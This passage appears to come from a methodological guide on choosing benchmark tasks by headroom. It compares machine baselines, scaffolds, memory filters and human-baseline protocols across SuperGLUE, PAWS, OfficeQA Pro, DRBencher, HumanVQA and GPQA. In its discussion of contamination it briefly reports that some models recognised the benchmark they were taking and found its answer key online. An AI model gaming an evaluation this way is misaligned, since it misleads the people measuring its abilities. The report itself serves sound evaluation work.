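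The SuperGLUE team's instructions may have lowered the score further. They asked workers whether two sentences "convey exactly the same meaning", so a strict worker might have rejected pairs that differ by one word, such as "formed" and "founded" for a band. Back-translation often produces such pairs, and the answer key labels most of them as paraphrases. But strictness probably explains only some of the errors. About 44% of the pairs in PAWS-Wiki are paraphrases, so workers would have had to reject more than a third of those to score 84% through strictness alone, and the instructions included examples in which small differences in wording were acceptable.

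The human estimate was therefore probably too low, and Wang and colleagues gave the wrong impression of how people compare with BERT on PAWS. But they were right to reject the task by their own standard. With a human baseline of 97.5 and BERT at 91.9, the gap is 5.6 points. Even a perfect human score would have made it only 8.1, which is still below the smallest gap among the accepted tasks.

The SuperGLUE team's machine score for PAWS, 91.9%, matches a BERT-base result in the PAWS paper. BERT-base scored 90.4% there after training on pairs with human-checked labels, and reached 91.9% only after additional training on 656,000 pairs labeled by the method that generated them. The match may be a coincidence, since BERT-large could have reached the same score without the additional pairs. But if the SuperGLUE team took the number from the PAWS paper, its machine baseline used far more training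 data than a simple system should. With the lower score, headroom against a human baseline of 97.5% would be 7.1 points, which is still too little.

BERT did well on PAWS only after training on similar examples. When Zhang, Baldridge and He trained it on QQP, the Quora duplicates task from GLUE, it scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on a version of PAWS made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85.0%. A team testing BERT without such examples would have found a large gap between BERT and humans and kept the task.

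Another benchmark, *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), did accept PAWS. It tests how well a model trained on a task in English does the same task in other languages, so it included PAWS-X, which adds professional translations of PAWS pairs into six languages. *XTREME* used 97.5% as the human baseline. A multilingual version of BERT averaged 81.9% across the languages, and XLM-R, the best model tested, averaged 86.4%. The gaps of 15.6 and 11.1 points are both large enough to pass the cut-off implied by SuperGLUE.

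The human figure in that comparison is again agreement among English readers. Nobody had measured people on the translations, but Hu and colleagues considered English performance a reasonable substitute. The gap was larger mainly because machines were now trained in one language and tested in several, which made PAWS hard for them again without any change to the English sentences.

### How many proposals failed on headroom?

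Two years later, Bowman and Dahl gave a simpler account of the selection than the original paper. They say the team had to exclude the "large majority" of submitted tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. This account doesn't fit the published results well, though Bowman helped create SuperGLUE and may have been drawing on results the team never published.

BERT matched or beat people on only three of the seven rejected tasks with scores: Quora Insincere Questions, Empathetic Reactions and PAWS-Wiki. The team rejected GAP, Ultra-Fine Entity Typing and Query Well-Formedness because people's lead of 4 to 6 points was too small. It rejected QuAC and STREUSLE because of their formats.

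If there were 30 proposals and the team accepted six, it rejected 24, of which the paper names nine. For BERT to have matched people on a large majority of the 30, it would have to have matched them on nearly all of the 15 unnamed rejections. But the team says it turned down many medical datasets because of access problems, and it lists licences and complex formats among its main reasons for removing proposals. Bowman's talk gives a total of 30 to 40 candidates, so there could be more unpublished tasks on which BERT matched people, but that total doesn't show how many there were.

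Why a proposal was rejected affects what we can infer about machines in 2019. If BERT really equalled people on most of the proposals, then most of the language tasks that researchers thought worth submitting were already too easy. A dataset rejected because of its licence is no evidence of this, since the team may never have run BERT on it.

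## Choosing and running the machine baseline

A task's headroom depends on which system produced the machine score. On PAWS, counting the BERT run with less training data raised the headroom from 5.6 points to 7.1. Builders can run several systems on each candidate task, from ones that never read the items to the strongest agents available, because each kind can expose a different problem.

### Five kinds of machine baseline

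The averages in the last column come from Wang and colleagues, and people average 89.8 on the same scale.

| Baseline | What the system uses | What a high score means | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Nothing from the item | One answer is too common, or the metric rewards guessing | 47.1 |
| Bag of words | The words, without their order | Individual words give the answer away | 44.3 |
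| Partial input or memory only | The item with something important removed | The missing part isn't needed | None |
| Standard pretrained model | The whole item, with the simplest set-up | Existing methods already do the task | BERT 69.0, BERT++ 71.5 |
| Strong current model with tools | The whole item, plus search, code or files | Little improvement is left to measure | None |

A baseline that always gives the most common answer is easy to test, but a team has to score it with the task's own metric. In MultiRC, a system marks each proposed answer to a question as true or false. Marking everything true gives an F1 of 61.1, which implies that about 44% of the answers are true. Marking everything false would be right more often, but its F1 would be zero.

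The bag-of-words system averages numerical representations of the words in a text, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". On CommitmentBank it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the most common answer and 83.6% for BERT. Without using word order, it therefore achieved about two-thirds of BERT's gain over the most common answer in accuracy, and about half in F1. Its overall average is low mainly because it scored zero F1 on MultiRC, apparently by marking almost every answer false.

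A partial-input baseline runs a model without some of the input that the task is supposed to require. If the score stays well above chance, the items contain a shortcut, as HellaSwag's endings did. *DR Pixel* (2026) uses this check on questions about figures and tables in research papers. It gives a model that can read only the papers' text four rounds of searching, and keeps a question only if the model fails to answer it. The same model must also succeed on questions that the text should answer. Otherwise, its failures on the figure and table questions might be due to poor searching.

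For questions about documents, the equivalent is a memory-only baseline, in which the model gets only the question. Builders who use several models have to decide how many correct answers disqualify a question. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI systems as scientific assistants, dropped a multiple-choice question only if both of its models answered it correctly. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) excluded a trivia question from its test set if even one model answered it correctly.

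Both rules make sense for their formats. On a question with four options, two models that guess at random will both be right 6% of the time, but at least one will be right 44% of the time. The stricter rule would throw out many good multiple-choice questions because of lucky guesses. Guesses are rarely right when the model has to write the answer itself.

### A simple or a strong baseline?

Once a system receives the whole item as input, the team has to decide how much effort to put into improving the system. The next table shows how SuperGLUE's headroom depends on that effort. The last column uses the best results other researchers had published by May 2019.

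| Task | Headroom with BERT | With BERT++ | With the best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11.6 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| CommitmentBank | 17.7 | 9.8 | Not given |
| RTE | 22.0 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| COPA | 29.4 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

A weak or badly tuned baseline makes a task look harder than it is, so a team that relies on one will accept tasks that a little more work would have shown to be easy. On CommitmentBank, BERT++'s extra training on a related dataset removed nearly half of the headroom. The task has only 250 training items, so much of the original gap probably came from too little training data. On COPA, the best published system removed another 10.6 points.

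Heavy tuning takes a lot of engineering time. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks on the set-up for two models. Repeating that for 30 candidate tasks would be impractical, and if some tasks got more attention than others, their scores would no longer be comparable. Heavy tuning also ties the selection to one system, because the surviving tasks are the ones that this system finds hard, and a different system may not.

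Wang and colleagues kept their effort even across tasks by using nearly the same simple recipe for each, and they left multi-task training to later researchers. A team can likewise use one simple recipe for all its candidate tasks and run the strong system only on those that pass. If a simple system already leaves little room for improvement on a task, a stronger one is unlikely to leave more.

Running a weak and a strong model on the same questions can also reveal errors in the answer key. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for questions used to train a search agent. The filter keeps a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. According to the report, when the weak model does better, the listed answer is often plausible but wrong.

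### The Winograd schemas

WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, had a headroom of 30.8 points because BERT did no better than always giving the more common answer. Many teams submitted that answer for every item, probably because a trained system could do worse. Many of the WNLI scores on the leaderboard therefore came from teams that chose not to attempt the task.

The jump to 90.4% within months came from data augmentation, in which researchers use simple rules to generate extra training examples. This cut the gap between the machine and human scores to about 5.5 points, although the items and the human score had not changed. The new systems may also have been better in other ways, but most of the earlier gap evidently reflected how little a system could learn from a very small training set.

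On WSC, SuperGLUE's version of the task, BERT again did no better than always giving the most common answer. Wang and colleagues blamed the small dataset and the lack of data augmentation, which had already worked on nearly the same problem. If augmentation had worked equally well on WSC, headroom would have been about 10 points instead of 35.7.

If the machine baseline scores at chance, the team has reason to try again before treating the gap as headroom. They can add training examples, change the answer format, or prompt a model that needs no task-specific training. If the score jumps, the first score was low mostly because the system hadn't been trained successfully.

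### Settings that change the score

A fine-tuned model's score depends heavily on the size of its training set. BERT's average on GLUE fell by 12 points when Nangia and Bowman limited it to 500 examples per task. A team can check whether too little data is holding its baseline back by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If the score still rises steeply between the last two runs, more data would probably close part of the gap.

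Fine-tuning also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the new classifier's random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. The result is especially sensitive to the seed when the dataset is small. It's better to average the results from several seeds than to report the best one, which would overstate how well the system normally performs.

Prompted models also vary between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% and 87% in two runs on the same 15 customer-service tasks, a difference of only two tasks. Both runs used identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is meant to minimise randomness. In the same study, putting solved examples in the prompt tripled the gap between Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but with this much noise the change could easily be due to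 chance.

The reasoning budget, meaning how much text a model may produce before it must answer, can largely determine a score. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about US Treasury documents with a limit of 50,000 tokens (word fragments). With web search switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limit before giving a final answer on about 80% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 did so on 2%. Comparing their accuracy in this test therefore largely measures how quickly they finish. Teams should count unfinished answers separately and raise the limit if there are many.

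Agents also need a scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, returns their results and determines when it stops. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. One scaffold also had different tools, so the scaffolds' design doesn't account for all of the 28 points. That figure also leaves out runs affected by a software bug, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14.

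Other recent comparisons give a mixed picture:

| Source | What it compared | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Test* (2026) | A neutral scaffold and the developer's own, on finding software vulnerabilities | Kimi-K2.6 rose from 3.7% to 16.7%, Qwen3.7-Max from 0% to 13.3% |
| *Harness-Bench* (2026) | Seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for Qwen |
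| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) | Scaffolds and models across many benchmarks | A range of 8.7 points, compared with 45.1 between models |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) | Entries on a public coding leaderboard | A median range of 15.6 points for the same model |

The leaderboard figure probably overestimates the scaffold's effect, because different teams submitted the entries at different times. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The Harbor figure is an average over many benchmarks, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. For most models, reasonable scaffolds seem to differ by roughly 5 to 10 points, with occasional gaps several times larger.

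That is about the size of the cut-off that SuperGLUE's scores imply, so the scaffold alone could decide whether a task passes. A team can reduce this risk by running at least two scaffolds on any task near its cut-off. It also needs to read some of the failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two scaffolds gave agents a different version of Node from the one the grader used. The mismatch crashed the grader in 13 trials, which counted as agent failures.

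Most of these problems lower the machine score and inflate headroom, but contamination from training data raises the score and reduces headroom. Answers can also leak through tools, because an agent with web access can look for the answer key during the test. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) cites cases in which models identified the benchmark they were taking and found its answers. OfficeQA Pro's questions and answers are also public, although Opsahl-Ong and colleagues saw no sign that the models they tested with web search had used them.

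### OfficeQA Pro: removing what models remember

Answering OfficeQA Pro's questions requires finding figures in 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins, reading them correctly and often using them in a calculation. The builders first removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. They were surprised by how much the models could recall, including average interest rates for December 1995 to the nearest hundredth.

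This left 246 questions. The builders then gave the documents to agents based on the same two models and moved the 113 questions that both agents answered correctly to an easier set. The remaining 133 make up OfficeQA Pro. This second step is adversarial filtering, so low scores on OfficeQA Pro are partly due to how its questions were selected.

By the time the paper appeared in March 2026, newer models could answer some of the surviving questions from memory. Without documents, each of the three models tested scored below 3%, or at most three questions, when answers had to be exact. When the builders accepted anything within 5% of the correct figure, the models scored between 17% and 24%. A benchmark with a more forgiving metric would have needed a much stricter memory filter, and any such filter has to be rerun when new models come out.

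The same 133 questions produce very different machine baselines depending on what the model receives. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | Under 1 |
| The question and web search | 11.3 |
| All the documents, as PDFs | 36.1 |
| All the documents, already converted to text | 56.4 |
| Only the relevant pages, as PDFs | 54.9 |
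| Only the relevant pages, already converted to text | 65.4 |

GPT-5.4 gave a single response in the first two rows and worked as a multi-step agent in the last four. If the benchmark is meant to test the whole job of finding and reading documents, the baseline to subtract is 36.1. Subtracting the memory-only score instead would add 35 points to the gap that an ordinary agent can already gain. The 20-point gain from converting the documents suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading old scans.

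OfficeQA Pro would have failed the headroom filter. On 30 questions from the combined easy and hard sets, three human annotators averaged 34.6% and three agents averaged 50.0%, with both groups working from the full collection of PDFs. OfficeQA Pro describes the benchmark as having substantial headroom because it measures from 100% rather than from the human score.

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a successor with 90 questions about a different set of Treasury records. Its builders removed questions that a model could answer with web search alone. Four leading models averaged 37.5% with the scaffolds supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic, and 52.8% with Databricks' own product, which includes document conversion. Databricks has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the size of the gain fits the earlier results.

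Strong baselines of this kind are expensive. Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $37.36 per attempt with the standard scaffold, because it repeatedly tried to convert large numbers of documents. At that price, one pass through the 90 questions costs about $3,400, before any repeats to measure noise.

### DRBencher: changing the model that filters

A team that filters questions with one model may end up with questions that are hard only for that model. Lee and colleagues tested this with DRBencher, a program that generates research questions. Each question gives clues to something without naming it and asks for a calculation about it, such as the air pressure at the top of a mountain. The program computes the answer from a database before it writes the question.

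The filter runs gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on each question ten times without tools, then ten times with a browser, databases and a Python interpreter. It discards any question that the model gets right at least five times in either round. The filter accepts answers within 5% of the correct figure, whereas later scoring requires them to be within 2%. The looser tolerance helps to remove questions whose answers the model can recall approximately.

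Lee and colleagues reran the filter with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, without changing how the program generated questions. The original filter kept 113 questions, and the new one kept 193, including 89 (78.8%) of the original 113. They conclude that the choice of model sets the level of difficulty but doesn't determine which questions or answers are valid.

The 89 shared questions are only 46% of those that Llama kept, which makes the overlap less reassuring. The 78.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the candidates Llama kept. If it kept 79%, two unrelated filters would, on average, overlap by about the same amount.

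Llama solved 24 of the 113 questions that gpt-oss couldn't solve reliably. If gpt-oss were simply the stronger model and difficulty were a single scale, Llama should have solved none of them. Some of the 24 were probably close to the threshold, where ten attempts can fall on either side by chance. Running gpt-oss through the filter a second time would give an estimate of how many, and a team that swaps models needs that comparison to separate real differences between the models from noise.

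The benchmark's main result also depends on whether the baseline model can use tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 20% of the final questions correctly, apparently without browsing. The published test settings list no tools, and the error analysis describes models recalling approximate figures from memory. The questions were designed to require browsing, so headroom calculated from the 20% would probably be much too large.

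## Choosing and running the human baseline

Wang and colleagues rejected tasks that were too hard for people "without extensive training". To apply that rule, a team has to decide which people the rule refers to and how much training counts as extensive. It also has to decide how long people get, which tools they may use, and how to combine several people's answers into one score. These decisions can change the human baseline, and therefore the headroom, by many points.

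### Two crowdworker protocols

SuperGLUE, which Nangia and Bowman also worked on, modelled its human baseline on their earlier one for GLUE. In both studies, crowdworkers read short instructions, practised on items from the development set and checked their answers against the key. Those who passed the practice stage went on to the test items.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Practice items | 20 | Between 5 and 30 |
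| Pass mark | 65% correct | The median score of all workers in practice |
| Test items per task | 500 (145 for WNLI) | 100 (all 146 for WSC) |
| Answers per item | Five, usually combined by majority vote | Five, combined by majority vote |
| Average pay per hour | $7.60 for practice, $17 for the test | $23.75 for both |

More practice usually raises the score, because people learn how the answer key treats borderline cases. Harder practice may help too. For CommitmentBank, SuperGLUE took its practice items from disputed examples it had left out of the benchmark. Workers also did a slightly different version of the task from BERT, because they chose from seven possible answers, which SuperGLUE then reduced to the three that BERT had to choose from.

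GLUE's pass mark is an absolute standard, and a low one. On a task with two possible answers, a worker who guessed every time would have about a 13% chance of passing by getting at least 13 of the 20 practice items right. Workers could also look at the correct answers and change their own. Nangia and Bowman knew this and set the pass mark only to encourage a reasonable effort, so their scores reflect the performance of almost anyone who tried.

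SuperGLUE's pass mark is relative, so it excludes about half of the workers however well or badly they all do. Its human baseline therefore measures the better half of the people who signed up, and should be higher than one produced by GLUE's method. But workers can pass a relative mark without understanding the task. On Empathetic Reactions, the workers who passed still agreed poorly with the answer key.

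The SuperGLUE filter is also noisy, since a worker could qualify after only five practice items. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a one in three chance of getting all five right. Such luck lets weaker workers through, but it doesn't inflate the human baseline, because the team measured that on new items.

Using more test items makes the score more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. One answer is worth a full point on a 100-item test and a fifth of a point on a 500-item test. The human score of 89.0 on BoolQ means the panel matched the answer key on 89 of 100 items, so two more misses would have reduced the task's headroom from 10 points to 8.

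Voting needs a rule for ties when there are more than two possible answers. On MNLI, which has three, about 2% of items ended in a tie. Nangia and Bowman broke these ties by choosing whichever tied answer was more common in the development set, which gave the panel a little information that its members didn't have.

Human scores on Winograd schemas roughly show how much these choices matter together. Nangia and Bowman cite an earlier study in which crowdworkers averaged 92.1%. Their own panels of five scored 95.9% on WNLI, and SuperGLUE's panels, drawn from the better half of its workers, scored 100% on WSC. The three studies used different items, so the protocols may not explain all of the difference, but the scores rise in the order we would expect from the protocols.

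### Time limits

A strict time limit can make a solvable task look much harder for people than it is. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about Korea that require searching the web. For its human baseline, native Korean speakers had up to 30 minutes for each of 60 questions. They got nine right (15%), while GPT-5.5 got 26 of the same questions (43%). Headroom is −28 points, so the task would fail the filter.

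The 15% human score in *K-BrowseComp* mostly reflects how rarely people could finish in half an hour. Of the 60 attempts, 44 ended at the time limit without an answer, and nine of the other 16 were correct. *K-BrowseComp* warns that the score doesn't measure what people could do with unlimited time. Before dropping a task because of a low human score, a team could give a few people several hours on a sample of the unanswered questions. If they still find no answers, the questions may be flawed.

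*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another test of web search, allowed two hours per question. Its six participants all had a master's degree or PhD and a background in language technology. Two experts judged each answer, and if it was wrong, the participant kept working until the two hours were up. Participants therefore seem to have had several attempts and to have known when an answer was wrong. A machine baseline with one attempt per question would be at a disadvantage, so the team would have to give the machine the same feedback or count only each person's first answer.

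A team can compare several time limits by testing people once. If it sets a generous limit and records when each person answers, it can work out how many items people had solved after 10, 30 and 60 minutes.

Some teams set a minimum time to stop people from rushing. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), whose questions each have at least two correct options, paid crowdworkers $0.84 per question and required them to spend at least two minutes on each. A worker who took exactly two minutes would earn $25.20 an hour, and one who took five would earn about $10. The minimum prevents instant guesses, but workers still earn the most per hour by answering as soon as the two minutes are up.

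### Tools

If people and machines have different tools, headroom partly measures that difference. *AGORA* (2026) avoided this problem when it tested people and AI agents on questions about collections of workplace documents. The people could use only a text editor with the same search program the agents had. They answered 33 of 40 questions correctly (82.5%), while the best model answered 24 (60%).

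The participants never worked on questions they had helped to write. After the test, they worked through all 40 questions again with the reference reasoning in front of them and confirmed every answer in the key, including those to the seven questions they had got wrong. This suggests that the errors were the participants' mistakes, not faults in the key. The check would have been stronger if different people had done it without seeing the reasoning, since a plausible explanation can persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

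A benchmark that tests models under more than one condition may need a human baseline for each. *SciPredict* (2026) asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments. It tests models both with and without background information, so its human participants answered each question once without the information and once with it. Each machine baseline can therefore be compared with a human baseline measured under similar conditions.

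Most teams, including those behind *SATA-BENCH* and *K-BrowseComp*, let people search the web but forbid them to use chatbots. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact-checkers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. That makes sense in a study of how people and AI complement each other, but the resulting score can't serve as an ordinary human baseline because it would include some of the machine's own ability. Subtracting the machine baseline from it would show how much people add to AI rather than how far AI is behind people.

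A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce online. The same study disabled copying and pasting, which slows down chatbot use but doesn't prevent it. For a task that depends on the ban, testing some people in a supervised room would show whether the online scores are believable.

### One person, a vote or the best person

The average score describes a typical person, while a majority vote usually comes closer to the highest score the answer key allows. The best person's score shows what an able individual can do, but luck inflates it. If 20 people who would each get 80% right in the long run took a 100-item test, the best of them would score about 87% by chance. To correct for this, a team should choose the best person using half of the items and report that person's score on the other half.

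*SATA-BENCH* collected nine answers to each question and picked one at random as the human answer. In expectation, this gives the same score as averaging the scores of all nine, but it's noisier because it uses only one answer per question. If a team keeps every answer, it can calculate an average, a vote and a best score without testing anyone again.

The human score should also match the way the machine is run. One model answer is most comparable with one person's answer, and a vote over several model answers is most comparable with a vote by several people. A panel is often better for measuring headroom, even when the model gives only one answer, but it makes the gap larger, so a team has to use the same method for every candidate task.

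Voting raises the human score only on items where most people agree with the answer key. If each person has a 30% chance of matching the key on an item, the majority of five independent people will match it only 16% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel will match it even less often.

### SuperGLUE's mixture of human scores

Wang and colleagues took half of their human scores from earlier papers, so the eight tasks don't share a protocol. Declerck and colleagues compared the methods and found that they differed in which items people answered, how the answers were combined, and how much people were paid.

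| Task | Test items people answered | Share of the test set | How the answers were combined | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3% | Vote of five | $23.75 |
| CommitmentBank | 100 | 40% | Vote of five | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 20% | Vote of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | 146 | 100% | Vote of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 | 17% | Vote of five | $17 |
| WiC | 300 | 21% | Average of four people | Not given |
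| MultiRC | 166 | 100% | Vote of four | Not given |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 100% | Not given | $3.60 |

Declerck and colleagues call the different test sets the most glaring problem, because systems answered every item while people usually answered only some. The problem is less serious if those items were chosen at random, since that makes the human score less precise but doesn't favour either side. A team can remove most of the problem by also scoring the machine on the items that people answered. The 100% figure for MultiRC may be too high, because its human score covers only part of the test set used for BERT++.

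Differences in how answers are combined are harder to correct, because they bias the scores in a particular direction. WiC averaged its human scores, and a vote would probably have given a higher result. SQuAD, a reading test in which people mark the answer to a question in a passage, has the same problem. Its first version took one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with those of the other workers. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimated human performance. The second version used a majority vote, so the human scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

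They also suggest that low pay made people do worse, particularly on ReCoRD, where the average was $3.60 an hour. This is plausible, but the tasks are too different for us to infer much about pay from the scores. People scored 91.7 on ReCoRD and 89.0 on BoolQ, where they earned more than six times as much. To test the effect properly, researchers would need to randomly assign workers on the same task to different rates.

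Declerck and colleagues tested six WiC items on 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, asking whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three items. For example, in the key, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 people said it didn't and seven said it did. Across all six items, about 52% of the individual answers matched the key, hardly better than guessing.

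The check doesn't show that the published human score of 80% is wrong. The three disputed items also appear in a list of problematic WiC items in the same paper, and nothing indicates that the six were a random sample. But the check shows that some WiC items are difficult for people because the answer key depends on how dictionaries divide a word's meanings, and the people who set the original human baseline hadn't seen those divisions. Giving them the dictionary definitions might have raised the score, but it would have changed the task.

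Borrowing a human score is even riskier when the new benchmark changes the items. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on versions of psychology experiments. Of its 31 human baselines for one level of the test, 24 come from the original studies' participant data, three come from published statistics, and four are targets the builders set. No human participants had yet taken *CogArena*'s own versions of the tasks.

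In *CogArena*'s picture recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the original photographs. People would therefore probably beat the borrowed human score, so comparing agents with that score makes them look better than they should. A team that used this score in the headroom filter might drop a good task. *CogArena* plans to replace all its borrowed scores by testing people on its own versions of the tasks.

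### HumanVQA: the same questions under four conditions

To measure the effect of a protocol, researchers have to change only how people see the items. *HumanVQA* did this for questions about images. It took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in total, and reduced each item to a choice between two answers. Of its 153 participants, 100 took this test online and 20 in a laboratory. The other 33 answered a smaller set of items with the original answer options.

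Participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for them to move their eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question only after the image, or both before and after it. The table shows the online participants' accuracy.

| | Image shown for 80 ms | Image shown for as long as people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

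The best and worst conditions differ by 14 points overall, and by 24 points on RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks. The researchers tested 20 models on the same items. Thirteen scored higher than people who had only glimpsed the image and read the question afterwards, but only six scored higher than people who had read the question first and taken their time.

These figures probably understate how reliable ordinary human baselines are, because few benchmark builders would show people an image for 80 milliseconds. The 5.2-point difference between reading the question before an untimed image and reading it afterward is more relevant, and it is still enough to decide whether a task with a headroom of around 10 points passes the filter.

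Screen size mattered less than timing. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher with images 6.7 inches wide than with images 2.5 inches wide. But participants couldn't zoom in, which may have lowered their scores a lot on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. They scored 60.6% in the best condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. On one V\* item, 13 of the 14 models in the stronger of the two groups tested answered correctly, but at most two of the roughly five people in each condition did.

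A team that used 60.6% as its human baseline might reject V\* as too hard for people, when the screen probably caused the low score. On Winoground, which tests whether a system can match similar captions and images, people scored 87.5% in the best condition, close to the published human score of 89.5%. The protocol can therefore affect human scores much more on one visual task than on another.

The number of answer options also changes the score, mainly because fewer options make guessing easier. On 192 items from benchmarks with more than two options, people in the best condition scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones, usually about four. Guessing would score 50% and about 25%, so people covered 47% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options and 44% with the original ones. A team that gives people a simplified version of a task can correct for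 guessing in a similar way, but it's safer to give people and machines the same options.

*HumanVQA* recommends that future comparisons show the question first, leave the image on screen for as long as people want, and use the same items, options and scoring for people and models. If the answer depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in. If they can't, researchers should report that the display may have limited people's scores.

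### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4%, or about 144 papers, compared their results with a human baseline. The exact figure depends on the reviewers' judgment. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 across all the review's questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

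Human baselines were more common in *HumanVQA*'s audit of image benchmarks, where 49 reports had one. Of the 47 that give a score, 40 put it above 70%. But 28 of the 49 don't give the number of participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't repeat the studies or tell how a different protocol might have changed the result, though the studies may still have been done carefully.

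Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist based on research about measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable claims that models have surpassed people. The checklist covers how to design, run and report a human baseline, so a team can use it before recruiting anyone.

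*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar reporting rules for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. A report should describe the participants and how the team recruited them, give their performance statistics, explain how they took the test, and list any differences from the AI's test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The rules are for companies' reports on finished models, but a team choosing tasks needs the same information to know whether its human and machine scores are comparable.

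Declerck and colleagues say a team should also publish participants' pay, nationality and languages, the text of the instructions, and each participant's answers. With the answers, another researcher could find the items people disagreed on, recalculate the score with a different voting rule, or rescore a machine on exactly the items people answered.

### Lay people or experts?

The right group of people depends on what the benchmark is for. SuperGLUE was meant to test ordinary English, so crowdworkers were a reasonable choice, but using experts could have changed which tasks qualified. On CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are acceptable, Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4. In an earlier study, a panel of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on a different set of 200 items. Using the linguists' score would raise headroom over BERT from 5.9 points to 10.8, enough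 to pass the cut-off that SuperGLUE's scores imply.

A high score from non-specialists is useful evidence that a task needs no special knowledge. *AGORA*'s participants were graduate researchers rather than certified professionals in the fields its documents cover, and they still scored 82.5%, so the questions evidently depend more on careful searching and arithmetic than on professional training. However, the participants were well educated and used to reading documents, so the general public might do worse.

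GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to require expertise and be "Google-proof". To check this, GPQA tested both people with PhD-level knowledge of the question's field and highly skilled people from outside it. The outsiders had unrestricted web access and at least 30 minutes.

Experts scored 65% on GPQA and skilled non-experts scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives the same expert figure. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* reports that the expert score rises to 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts identified, and that the best GPT-4 system scored 39% when GPQA came out. That system beat the non-experts but not the experts, so the task had headroom only if the experts were the baseline.

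| Human baseline | Human score | Headroom over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | −5 |
| Experts | 65% | 26 |
| Experts, discounting identified mistakes | 74% | 35 |

SuperGLUE's rules would exclude GPQA, because most college-educated people can't solve it. GPQA treats its low non-expert score as a sign of success, because the score suggests that a system with a capable person's search skills couldn't get far by looking up the answers.

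Comparing the two human scores also helps check the answer key. If the key were mostly wrong or arbitrary, knowing the field wouldn't help, and both groups would do about equally badly. The experts' 31-point lead shows that much of the key reflects real knowledge of the field. A team building a specialist benchmark can use this comparison to tell hard questions from flawed ones.

The experts missed 35% of the GPQA questions, and the mistakes they later identified account for only nine of those percentage points. The rest could be due to errors in the key, ambiguous wording or gaps in the experts' knowledge. The adjusted score of 74% is generous because it adds back the mistakes experts recognised later but doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Even with that score, GPQA would fail the 85% minimum from the worked example.

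Later results suggest that such a minimum would have been too strict. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top model score of 95.45% for September 2026 on Diamond, a selected subset of 198 GPQA questions. Contamination may have raised that score, and the 65% human baseline is for the whole dataset, although Artificial Analysis prints it alongside Diamond results. Even so, a model could hardly match the answer key on 95% of the questions if many of the answers were arbitrary. For at least this part of GPQA, 65% was probably a poor estimate of the highest possible score.

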